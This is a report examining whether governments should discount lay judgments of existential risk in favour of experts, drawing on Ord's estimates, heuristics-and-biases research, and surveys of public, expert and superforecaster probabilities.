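# Expert and Public Estimates of Existential Risk in Policy

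## The argument for setting public judgment aside

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The definition includes more than extinction because people could survive a disaster and still lose almost everything their descendants might have had. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples of such disasters: a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning; a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to take permanent control of the world; or extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

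No existential catastrophe has happened in recorded history, so a government that wants to prevent one cannot estimate its probability from past records, as an insurer does with house fires. It has to rely on judgment, which could come from scientists who work on the hazards, skilled forecasters, or the citizens who will pay for whatever the government does. One argument, with roots in cognitive psychology, is that policy should rely on the experts and set public judgments aside, because ordinary people judge these risks by mental shortcuts that lead them to underestimate the danger.

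### One estimate, and what kind of number it is

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He called the figure his "best guess" in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He gave a separate number for each danger and kept these subjective estimates apart from the figures that scientists can defend.

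| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI at odds with human values) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
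| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

If these risks were independent, they would combine to about 18%, close to 1 in 6. Nearly all of that comes from the top four rows, where there is the least data. For AI, Ord multiplied a chance of about 50% that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Both figures are judgments, not based on counts of anything.

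Estimates of asteroid risk rely more on observation. Astronomers have searched the sky for asteroids more than ten kilometres across and plotted their orbits. They estimate that the chance of one hitting Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century, and at most about 1 in 150 million in the coming century. Ord still had to add some judgment of his own, because nobody knows whether humanity would survive the impact.

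In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, a data scientist uses dice and weather to show how Ord's 1 in 6 differs from a probability that can be checked. Anyone can confirm that a fair die shows a three about one time in six by rolling it many times. A forecaster who often announces a 1 in 6 chance of rain has good calibration (a match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen) if rain follows about one time in six. Extinction can't be checked by counting repeated cases, so Ord's figure is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly one informed person expects the event given his evidence. The data scientist sees some use in the order of the estimates, with AI far above climate change and climate change far above asteroids, but would place AI much lower.

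Ord acknowledges in the caption to his table that each estimate could easily be three times higher or lower, so the 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics could be anything from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, an otherwise admiring review, questions whether even that range is wide enough. The total also includes a political forecast, because Ord expects humanity to respond to the dangers. He told Wiblin and his colleagues that the risk would be about 1 in 3 if people carried on mostly ignoring them. In 2024, Ord reviewed the biggest risks again in *The Precipice Revisited* and judged that nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much.

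### The argument in five steps

A heuristic is a mental shortcut for answering a hard question quickly, often well enough. A bias is an error that leans in a predictable direction, unlike random error. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman connected the two in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) with an example from eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This rule is partly valid because nearby things do look sharper, but people tend to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in clear air.

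Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probabilities in much the same way. With the availability heuristic, for instance, they estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested that people may well underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody remembers one. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) attributes the neglect of such risks directly to the heuristic.

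In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) based a theory of politics on this idea. He holds that an "unavailability heuristic" and "mass numbing" (a dulling of feeling as the number of victims grows) lead societies to neglect rare catastrophes. The public tends to be more concerned than experts about vivid and familiar dangers, but Wiener argues that experts are more concerned about rare catastrophes.

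With its unspoken steps filled in, the case against relying on the public looks like this:

1. People judge catastrophic risks by heuristics.
2. For unprecedented risks, the resulting errors run towards underestimation.
3. Experts err less.
4. Policy should follow the more accurate estimate.
5. So policy should discount lay judgments, meaning the judgments of people with no special training in the risk or in forecasting.

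Wiener's own conclusion is more modest. He argues that the inability to learn from experience justifies precaution, and that precaution needs careful analysis because a measure against one catastrophe can raise the risk of another. The reformers described in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) also stop short of step 5. They want to counter the same biases in officeholders, so they support bodies such as commissioners for future generations, which would make lawmakers consider long-term effects. The psychological evidence so far does not distinguish voters from ministers or scientists, so that distinction depends entirely on premise 3.

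It is also unclear who the experts are, so a government that resolved to follow them would have to decide which ones. A domain expert is a person who works professionally on the risk in question. A superforecaster is a person with an outstanding record of accuracy on short-range forecasting questions, which may be little evidence of how well they can forecast events decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the results of a 2022 tournament that included both groups. The median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a global catastrophe, defined as an event in which more than 10% of people die within five years, the medians were 20% for domain experts and 9% for superforecasters. The influenza of 1918, which Wiblin and colleagues estimate killed 3 to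 6% of the world's population, would not have counted. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's estimates.

Premise 2 goes well beyond what premise 1 supports. Tversky and Kahneman described heuristics as usually effective, and availability can raise or lower a person's estimate of a risk. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who has argued for giving expert agencies a large role in regulating risk, gives an example in The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios*. He writes that people who recall false alarms underreact to a hurricane warning, while those thinking of real disasters are far more likely to protect themselves.

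At least one audience gave estimates far above the experts'. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. The comparison proves little about citizens in general, because people who choose to attend such an event are a poor sample of the public and the two surveys differed in wording and answer format. Still, premise 2 would lead us to expect a gap in the opposite direction.

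As for premise 4, an estimate can be more accurate than the public's and still be too poor to justify a costly law. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar argument. It accepts forecasting as an academic activity, and as a possible help to companies, but opposes its use in public policy. It argues that a government imposing large and unequal costs owes an explanation to the people who bear the most, and that a speculative probability does not count as one.

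For premises 1 and 2, this report covers the psychology of mental shortcuts, then surveys of the public. For premise 3, it covers how forecasts are made, checked and combined. Premise 4 and the conclusion depend on how a government should treat mistaken fears, who has the right to decide, and how an uncertain probability enters a policy decision. The parts that follow take up these topics in this order.

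### What it would mean to discount a judgment

Even someone who accepts all four premises might not know what a government should do to set public judgment aside. Suppose citizens put the chance of some catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and experts put it at 1 in 100. The government could ignore the citizens' estimate and plan on 1 in 100. It could instead give their estimate less weight than the experts'. With weights of one quarter and three quarters, the average is 0.775%, or about 1 in 130. Or it could correct for a known error. If research had established that people understate risks of this kind by a factor of five, the government would multiply the citizens' estimate by five and treat the result, 1 in 200, as evidence in its own right.

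Ignoring lay answers, giving them less weight and correcting them each require different evidence. Ignoring them makes sense only if they contain no information that the experts lack. Giving them less weight makes sense if they are noisy but still informative. Correcting them requires an error with a stable direction and size. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms light is still useful once its owner knows about the error. Because a bias is an error with a stable direction, Premise 2 fits correcting lay answers better than ignoring them, and the case for ignoring them weakens as the public's errors become more predictable.

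The factor of five is hard to establish for extinction. Researchers can check public estimates of the risk from a disease or a type of accident against death statistics, but there are no such statistics for extinction. They could borrow a correction from familiar risks, but it is doubtful that it would carry over if Wiener is right that the public treats rare catastrophes differently. They could instead treat the experts' figure as the truth and measure the public's error against it, but the correction would then simply turn the public's 1 in 1,000 into the experts' 1 in 100, and the government would still be ignoring the public's estimate.

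### Probability, worry and priority

A survey can ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much it worries them, or how high a priority it should be for the government. One person's answers to these questions can differ widely, even though all three can be labelled risk perception. A parent may worry more about a 1% danger to their child than about a 10% danger to strangers a century from now. Priority also depends on how bad the outcome would be, what else needs money, and whether the government can deal with the risk competently. Someone who gives AI a 1 in 10 chance of ending humanity, but thinks officials would only make matters worse, might reasonably want it low on the government's list, so a low priority ranking does not necessarily mean a low estimate of the risk.

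Of these measures, only a stated probability can be accurate or inaccurate in the sense that premises 3 and 4 need. Two studies of public opinion that Nathan and Hyams cite show why this matters. Evidence from Bruce Tonn's study suggests that people do not expect existential risks to come about in the next 500 years. Because this is a belief about what will happen, a specialist in pandemics or nuclear weapons can claim to know better. Schubert and colleagues found signs that people do not consider human extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that falls short of it. Expertise in pathogens gives nobody special authority over that value judgment.

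Wiener's contrast between experts and the public has a similar gap, because it compares their levels of concern. The public could be less concerned because it thinks a catastrophe is less likely, as premise 2 requires. But it could also think a catastrophe is just as likely and be unable to feel much about a billion deaths, as mass numbing would predict. In that case, the experts would have no probability error to correct.

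## How mental shortcuts shift judgments of catastrophic risk

Premise 2 claims that errors about unprecedented dangers tend to be underestimates. Psychologists have tested mental shortcuts on death statistics, dice, insurance and drowning birds, but hardly ever on extinction. Whether a shortcut supports the premise therefore depends on which way it moved people's answers in the experiments and whether it would move them the same way for an event that has never happened.

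### Judging by what comes to mind

People using the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people guess the opposite because words are easier to recall by their first letter.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues applied the idea to risk. They asked volunteers in Oregon how many Americans died in a year from each of 41 causes. To give one group a sense of scale, they said that car accidents killed 50,000. Here are some of that group's average answers (geometric means, which stop a few enormous guesses from dominating).

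| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 3,009 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The guesses rose with the true figures, so people knew roughly which causes of death were common. But they guessed too high for causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year, and too low for causes that killed more. They also seemed to guess higher for dramatic causes. Homicide killed slightly fewer people than emphysema, yet the average guess for homicide was nearly three times as high.

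Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, two of the psychologists who worked on that study, looked to newspaper coverage to explain people's errors. In 1979 they published a count of the deaths reported in two newspapers. Yudkowsky reports correlations of 0.85 and 0.89 between people's errors and the papers' selective coverage, where 1 would be a perfect match.

*The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the 1978 figures together with two later versions of the study, from Germany and Switzerland, and supported only half of what became a standard story about risk, that people overestimate dramatic deaths because the media dwell on them. In all three studies, the media gave dramatic deaths far more attention than their numbers warranted, but only the 1978 respondents reliably overestimated them. Taken together, the three sets of answers favoured no difference between dramatic and quiet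 causes by between five and seven to one. The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances was a better predictor of their guesses.

Pachur compared rankings, so his result doesn't affect the finding that people's estimates span a narrower range than the true figures. *Perceptions of control over different causes of death* reports the same pattern in Britain, where people underestimated deaths from cancer and heart disease and overestimated deaths from rarer causes, such as injuries and infections.

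The implications for extinction risk depend on which part of this evidence one applies. Yudkowsky applies the part about memory, arguing that people underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody remembers one. Pachur's result supports his argument. If people judge risks mostly by recalling cases among people they know, they have no cases of human extinction to recall, and films and news reports may have little influence.

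Lichtenstein and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same heuristic. They suspected that people judging hazards without good statistics, such as genetic engineering and nuclear waste, would again overestimate rare events and give vivid ones too much weight, perhaps even more than they did with familiar causes of death. The smallpox figure slightly supports their view, since respondents attributed dozens of deaths a year to a disease that was killing no one in the United States. But smallpox had killed many people in the past, so it is an imperfect stand-in for something unprecedented.

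People's behaviour towards floods also supports premise 2. According to Yudkowsky, people refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised and priced far below its fair value. He quotes a 1962 study by Robert Kates, who suggested that people don't worry about losses greater than those from floods they have recently lived through. Dams and levees can increase the average yearly damage because they stop minor floods, which leads people to take fewer precautions. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, describes a similar pattern with earthquakes, where insurance purchases jump after one strikes, then decline steadily as memories fade.

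A society that has survived world wars and pandemics might likewise assume that nothing worse can happen. This seems to me the most plausible way that availability could lead to premise 2.

Low insurance sales are weak evidence of how likely homeowners think a disaster is. A homeowner may turn down insurance because money is short or because he expects the government to pay for repairs.

### Judging by feeling

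People using the affect heuristic judge how dangerous something is by how good or bad they feel about it. Yudkowsky describes a 2000 study in which Finucane and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. When the information made the benefits look larger, people also rated the risks as smaller, although they had learned nothing about the risks, and information that made the risks look larger led them to rate the benefits as smaller. Time pressure made the effect much stronger.

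Professionals also do this when they know little about what they are judging. In a 2001 study by Ganzach, financial analysts judged unfamiliar stocks as either good (high return, low risk) or bad (low return, high risk). When they knew the stocks well, they expected the riskier ones to have higher returns, as economic theory predicts.

The direction of the error therefore depends on a technology's reputation. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will tend to underestimate its dangers, while someone who dislikes the companies building it will tend to overestimate the dangers. Yudkowsky gives his younger self as an example. He expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology, and it caused him no anxiety. The finding should apply well to AI and biotechnology, where great benefits and great dangers have the same source. It applies less to asteroids, because they have no benefits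 that could bias people's estimates of the risk.

People's feelings also respond poorly to numbers. In 1993, Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much extra tax they would accept to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Psychologists call this scope neglect. In Kahneman's explanation, people picture a single exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and how strongly they react to that image determines how much they offer. Others have suggested that people pay for the satisfaction of doing some good, or have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment".

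The amount people will pay to reduce a risk also responds weakly to its size when human lives are at stake. In a study of chlorinated drinking water by Carson and Mitchell, the stated risk of death rose by a factor of 600, but the amount people would pay to remove it rose only by a factor of four, from $3.78 to $15.23.

Of all these results, scope neglect probably carries over best to extinction, where the number of victims is as large as possible. Some direct evidence comes from research reported in *The Psychologist*, which asked people to compare the step from no catastrophe to one with survivors with the step from there to extinction. Those who scored higher on a test of overriding gut instinct were more likely to call the step to extinction the greater one. The researchers thought that deliberation might lead people to see extinction as uniquely bad, but a correlation can't establish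 that.

Scope neglect, like mass numbing, is an error in how strongly people feel, and their probability estimates may still be sound. A government worried about scope neglect would have reason to adjust what the public is willing to pay for prevention, but not the public's estimate of the risk.

### Anchors, stories and confidence

People estimating a number they don't know tend to start from whichever number is at hand and adjust too little. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this effect, called anchoring, by having people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then asking them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 45% among those who saw the wheel stop at 65, and 25% among those who saw a much lower number. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

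The death-statistics experiment contains a less artificial example. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave two groups different starting points, telling the first that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and the second that electrocution killed 1,000. The second group's guesses were lower for most causes. Infectious hepatitis, for example, killed 677 people a year, which the first group overestimated at 907 and the second underestimated at 328.

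Anchoring should matter even more for extinction, because hardly anyone has their own figure to start from. The anchor could be a number in a news story or a survey's answer format. Yudkowsky worries that films can be anchors too. He writes that reporters who mention *The Terminator* in stories about AI know it is fiction but treat it rather like a historical case. Such an anchor would raise estimates, which is in some tension with his suggestion that people underestimate extinction because they have no examples of it.

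Each detail added to a story about the future makes it less likely to come true, but people often find the detailed version more probable. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example of this conjunction fallacy, 88 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. About 89% of them ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

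Professional analysts made the same mistake at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities. Other psychologists have found that the fallacy becomes much less common when the question asks how many women out of 100 fit each description, so Yudkowsky's claim that no test has explained the fallacy away is too strong.

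People make the opposite mistake when an outcome can come about in many ways. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, and people tend to guess lower. Human extinction is such an outcome because any of several disasters could cause it, including some nobody has thought of. Survey respondents might therefore overestimate the chance that a terrorist releases an engineered virus from a stolen sample, but underestimate the chance of extinction from any cause.

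Overconfidence means being surer of an answer than one's accuracy justifies. Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges they were 98% certain contained the true value of some quantity, such as total US egg production. About 2% of the true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but 42.6% did. In another study, when people gave odds of a million to one or more that they were right, they were right only 90% of the time.

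Overconfidence tends to support premise 2. Most people presumably think extinction is unlikely, and someone who is too sure of that will say one in a million when one in a thousand would be more reasonable. But overconfidence can also exaggerate a danger. In a study of 1,531 patients with a cough, doctors gave one group an average 88% chance of having pneumonia, and fewer than 20% of that group had it. Expertise doesn't offer much protection against overconfidence either. Seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would cause its clay foundation to fail, each giving a range with a 50% chance of being right, and none of the ranges included the actual height. If overconfidence is a reason to doubt the public's estimates, it is also a reason to doubt premise 3.

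### Learning from experience and learning from descriptions

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of seeing none in 30 years is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. Most people who judge the risk by their own experience will therefore underestimate it, while the minority who have lived through a disaster will overestimate it. Nobody who answers a survey can have lived through human extinction, so there is no such minority for that risk, however high it has been each year.

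People who read about a rare event tend to err the other way. In experiments published in 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues asked people to choose between gambles. Some participants read a description of the possible outcomes and their odds, while others learned about them by pressing buttons on a screen, with each press producing one outcome. Those who read the odds chose as though rare outcomes deserved more weight than their probabilities justified, and those who sampled chose as though rare outcomes deserved less. The samplers did so partly because they stopped after a small number of presses, so many of them had seen the rare outcome less often than its odds would suggest, or never.

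People learn from decades of ordinary life that the world does not end, so they might neglect the danger of extinction on most days. But when they do think about extinction, they are probably responding to a description in an article, a speech or a survey question. The same person might therefore give the danger too much weight when answering a pollster.

The analogy is imperfect, though, because the experiments measured choices between gambles, and people can give a rare outcome too much weight in a choice even when they know its exact probability. Someone who buys a lottery ticket, for example, may know the odds.

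### The tragedy of the uncommons

Wiener offers the fullest account of why societies neglect rare catastrophes. His phrase "the tragedy of the uncommons" adapts "the tragedy of the commons," in which many people have reasons to overuse something they share, such as a fishery, and everyone ends up worse off. Societies can learn from such experiences and agree on rules, but they can't learn this way from a catastrophe that happens only once.

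Wiener had set out much of the explanation six years earlier in a talk to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, Wiener (2010) pointed out that governments often act on a risk after a crisis has alarmed the public. The rarest catastrophes may arrive without any such earlier crisis, and mass numbing then dulls the response to the number of lives at stake. Politicians and companies also see little near-term reward for preventing something that may not happen for centuries. The threat of punishment does little to deter those who create the danger, because a bank that expects a bailout can gamble and an institution that would perish in the catastrophe has no penalty to fear afterwards. Wiener's examples ranged from financial collapse and extreme climate change to asteroids and black holes.

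Wiener drew public and expert concern as two curves, with the public's dropping below the experts' for the rarest catastrophes. The sketch is a hypothesis, and he put a question mark in its heading.

This is a persuasive explanation of neglect but much weaker support for premise 2, because half of it has nothing to do with misjudging probability. A minister who correctly believes a terrible pandemic is likely within 50 years may still prefer to spend money on hospitals that will open before the next election.

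The availability argument also depends on the danger staying out of mind. In *Apocalypse now or later?*, Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori (2024) studied Italians' perceptions of the risk of nuclear war in connection with the war in Ukraine, and found that they mirrored Italian news coverage and shifts in its emotional tone. Nuclear war has never destroyed a civilisation, but it can still become vivid, and how easily people call such a risk to mind may change from one year to the next.

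Wiener did not want governments to try to address every conceivable disaster. He noted that the number of scenarios grows as one considers lower probabilities. He proposed that central oversight bodies, such as the White House office that reviews US regulations, prompt other agencies to study and act on the serious ones.

### When the public worries more than the experts

Another line of research predicts that the public will worry too much about new technologies. Starting in the 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate the risks of various activities and technologies, then looked for the qualities that made something seem risky. The two main groups of qualities were dread, which covers dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and unfamiliarity, which covers dangers that are new, invisible or poorly understood.

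Nuclear power had a lot of both. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rated it the riskiest item on the list. Members of a business and community club put it eighth. Experts considered nuclear power much less risky than the lay groups did, but worried more about X-rays, surgery and swimming.

An engineered pandemic and an AI system beyond human control both seem dreadful and unfamiliar. If so, Slovic's research suggests that the public will be more concerned than experts, which is the reverse of Wiener's prediction. Slovic and Wiener can both be right if public concern depends on how easily people can picture the danger. People could picture the danger of nuclear power because they associated it with the atomic bomb, but few have any picture of a physics experiment destroying the Earth. AI and pandemics are now closer to nuclear power in this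 respect. But ratings of how risky something seems may reflect how terrible or unfair it would be as well as how likely it is, so they don't show that the public overestimates the probability.

Sunstein describes a broader comparison that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made in the late 1980s. The public's five greatest health worries included nuclear accidents, radioactive waste, hazardous waste dumps and river pollution from factories, none of which the agency's experts ranked high. The experts did rank indoor air pollution and indoor radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses) high, but the public ranked them lowest. The EPA noted with concern that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's priorities.

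By the experts' standard, the public worried too much about some hazards and too little about others. That standard is open to question because the comparison relied on the EPA's own staff to judge which hazards were serious. Sunstein sides with the experts and thinks sensible policy should follow the statistical evidence, though he acknowledges that public officials are just as prone to use the availability heuristic. If he is right, the EPA comparison is a reason to give lay rankings less weight, but not to adjust every lay estimate upwards, as one would if the public always underestimated risk.

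### Does a net underestimate follow?

The table gives the likely effect of each mechanism on a person's estimate of extinction risk.

| Mechanism | Likely effect on the estimate | How well the evidence carries over |
|---|---|---|
| No remembered cases | Down | Plausible, but the experiments used familiar causes of death |
| Vivid news and fiction | Up | Uncertain; Pachur found little effect on estimates of deaths |
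| Squeezing the range | Up | Partly; the rarest causes of death came out too high |
| Past disasters as an upper limit | Down | Plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from insurance |
| Affect | Up or down, depending on attitudes | Well for AI and biotechnology |
| Scope neglect | None, though it weakens concern | Well |
| Anchoring | Towards the anchor | Well, because few people have a figure in mind |
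| Conjunction fallacy | Up for detailed scenarios | Well; professional forecasters made the same error |
| Neglect of multiple causes | Down for the total risk | Well |
| Overconfidence | Usually down, if people start out thinking extinction unlikely | Well, for experts too |
| Learning from experience | Down | Partly; the experiments measured choices |
| Learning from descriptions | Up | Partly; the experiments measured choices |
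| Dread and unfamiliarity | Up | Partly; the ratings did not measure probability |

Theory alone cannot show that people underestimate extinction risk overall, because the mechanisms push estimates in different directions and nobody has established how strong each one is for extinction. Suppose the lack of remembered cases lowers people's estimates by a factor of 10, and squeezing the estimates into a narrower range raises them by a factor of 20. The estimates would then be twice the true figure. With the two factors swapped, they would be half of it.

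The theory does support the narrower prediction that premise 2 is most likely to hold for people who have given extinction little thought and who have to estimate the total risk from all causes without seeing a number first. They are subject to most of the downward pressures and few of the upward ones.

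## What the public estimates, and how the question changes the answer

Surveys should be able to test Premise 2, which is a claim about direction. Researchers asked American college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the typical estimate was 1 in 20. It fell to 1 in 15 million when they asked the same people again in a different way.

### Two answers from one sample

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that survey alongside its 2022 tournament. It recruited 912 American college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires, and asked them about the same risks as the experts and superforecasters, with answers given as percentages. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director recalled that the public's answers fell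 between those of the two specialist groups, which made him wonder whether the tournament had taught anyone anything.

The institute then went back to the same people with a list of ten events with known probabilities. For example, a tossed coin has a 1 in 2 chance of landing tails, a person has a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and a random newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president. After reading the list, people estimated the chance of each catastrophe by filling in the X in "1 in X".

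| Median estimate | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Public, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as "1 in X" after the examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Domain experts | 6% | 3% |

The public's estimate of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million. With eight billion people alive, that is the difference between 400 million expected deaths and about 530. The public's estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000.

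The question format also changes the result of the test of premise 2. When asked for a percentage, the public gave a probability of extinction five times the superforecasters' and just below the domain experts'. When asked for a "1 in X" figure, the public gave a probability 150,000 times lower than the superforecasters'. But the second comparison uses answers from different methods. When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried the new method on experts or superforecasters, so nobody knew how far their estimates would have fallen.

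The institute introduced the "1 in X" format and also showed people a list of rare events before they answered. Either change could have lowered the estimates, so the format may not account for the whole drop.

There is some evidence that the number format alone affects how serious a risk seems. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), the same risk sounds worse to readers as "1 in 20" than as "5%".

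That research is about how people read numbers, and the survey asked people to produce them, but the findings fit the direction of the change. Someone who wants to express a very small chance may write 1%. The same person may add a few zeros to "1 in 100" because it sounds like a real danger. People also mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, and odds of one in many millions in lotteries.

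There is also evidence that the examples influenced people's answers. In a follow-up, the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest probability still on it. They were apparently using the list as a scale, which is close to the anchoring that Tversky and Kahneman described. Karger was unsure whether they had a poor grasp of small probabilities or just meant that the risk is very low.

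A cleaner experiment would use four groups. Half the people would answer in percentages and half in the form "1 in X", and half of each would see the examples. If people who saw the examples and answered in percentages also gave answers in the millionths, the examples would be responsible.

The lower answers are almost certainly too low if people meant them literally. A species with a 1 in 15 million chance of dying out every 78 years would last, on average, for more than a billion years, while mammal species typically last about a million. Humans are unusually numerous and widespread, which should help them survive, but they have also built nuclear weapons, which add to the risk. The 5% figure can't be checked against the history of other species in this way, because most of the risk in estimates like Ord's comes from technologies with no long record.

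Senior officials can have trouble with small probabilities too, not just people on survey websites. Karger recalled a podcast interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

### What people mean by 1%

A smaller study, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, shows how people use the low end of the percentage scale. An intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, surveyed 395 Americans online in July 2018. Respondents completed a sentence by typing the percentage chance that humans would go extinct within 50, 100 and 500 years.

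| Answer | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Share answering exactly 0% | 34% | 20% | 7% |
| Share answering between 0% and 1% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Share answering exactly 1% | 19% | 12% | 9% |
| Share answering 50% or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |

Respondents could enter decimals such as 0.01, but hardly anyone did. For the next 50 years, 58% put the chance of extinction at 1% or less, and nearly all of those typed either 0 or 1. A 0 could mean that the respondent thought extinction was impossible or rounded down from one in a million, and a 1 could mean one in a hundred or just "very unlikely".

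The median estimates for 100 and 500 years are consistent with a roughly constant risk. A risk of 5% per century would add up to about 23% over five centuries, close to the 20% people gave. The 50-year median doesn't fit this pattern, since a 1% risk in the first half of the century leaves about 4% for the second half. People may expect the danger to grow, or they may just pick a larger round number when the period is longer.

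These figures also qualify Bruce Tonn's finding that people don't expect existential risks to come about in the next 500 years. Most of the 395 would agree in the sense that they put the chance below one half, but people who put it at 20% are far from dismissing the possibility.

Earlier surveys had asked people to choose from a list of probabilities, and the results were inconsistent. The 2018 study describes several that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017, which offered 18 options, six of them below 1%. Two samples of more than 200 people answered the same question about the next 50 years. The median was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other, a 100,000-fold difference.

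This result may have more to do with how medians work than with an unreliable survey. If 51 of 100 people answer 1% and 49 answer one in ten million, the median is 1%. If two people then switch to the lower answer, the median becomes one in ten million, although the other 98 answers are the same. When a sample is divided between people who think extinction is a real possibility and people who consider it negligible, a small change can move the median enormously. This could also explain part of the drop among the 912 graduates.

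In another survey, in 2013, Randle and Eckersley asked 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia about the next 100 years. The lowest option, 1 in 100, was labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "Slight possibility". Respondents who chose by the label could therefore be recorded as estimating 20%, even if they would never have typed that number themselves.

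Even so, 24% of them put the chance of extinction at 50% or more. A similar minority appears in all of these percentage surveys, including those from long before AI was a common topic. It is hard to argue that these people underestimate the danger, even if the median citizen does.

The 395 Americans were also surprisingly confident in their 100-year estimates. Their median confidence was 65 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the most common answer was 100. Yet 49 of them volunteered in the comments that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. Respondents may have been confident that the risk was small without being confident in any particular number.

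Respondents' estimates of extinction risk were only weakly related to how much priority they wanted the government to give to preventing extinction. The correlation was about 0.18, so one accounts for about 3% of the variance in the other. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median respondent thought the government gave prevention a priority of 2.5 and should give it 6.2. Crude measurement probably weakened the correlation, and people may want more priority for almost anything a survey mentions. Still, persuading citizens that extinction is more likely might do little to change what they ask of their government.

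### Where the public is clearly lower

The clearest case of the public giving lower estimates than specialists concerns a much smaller disaster. It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *Introducing LEAP*. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from the survey's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

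One question concerned the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The public put it at 35%, the median expert at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%.

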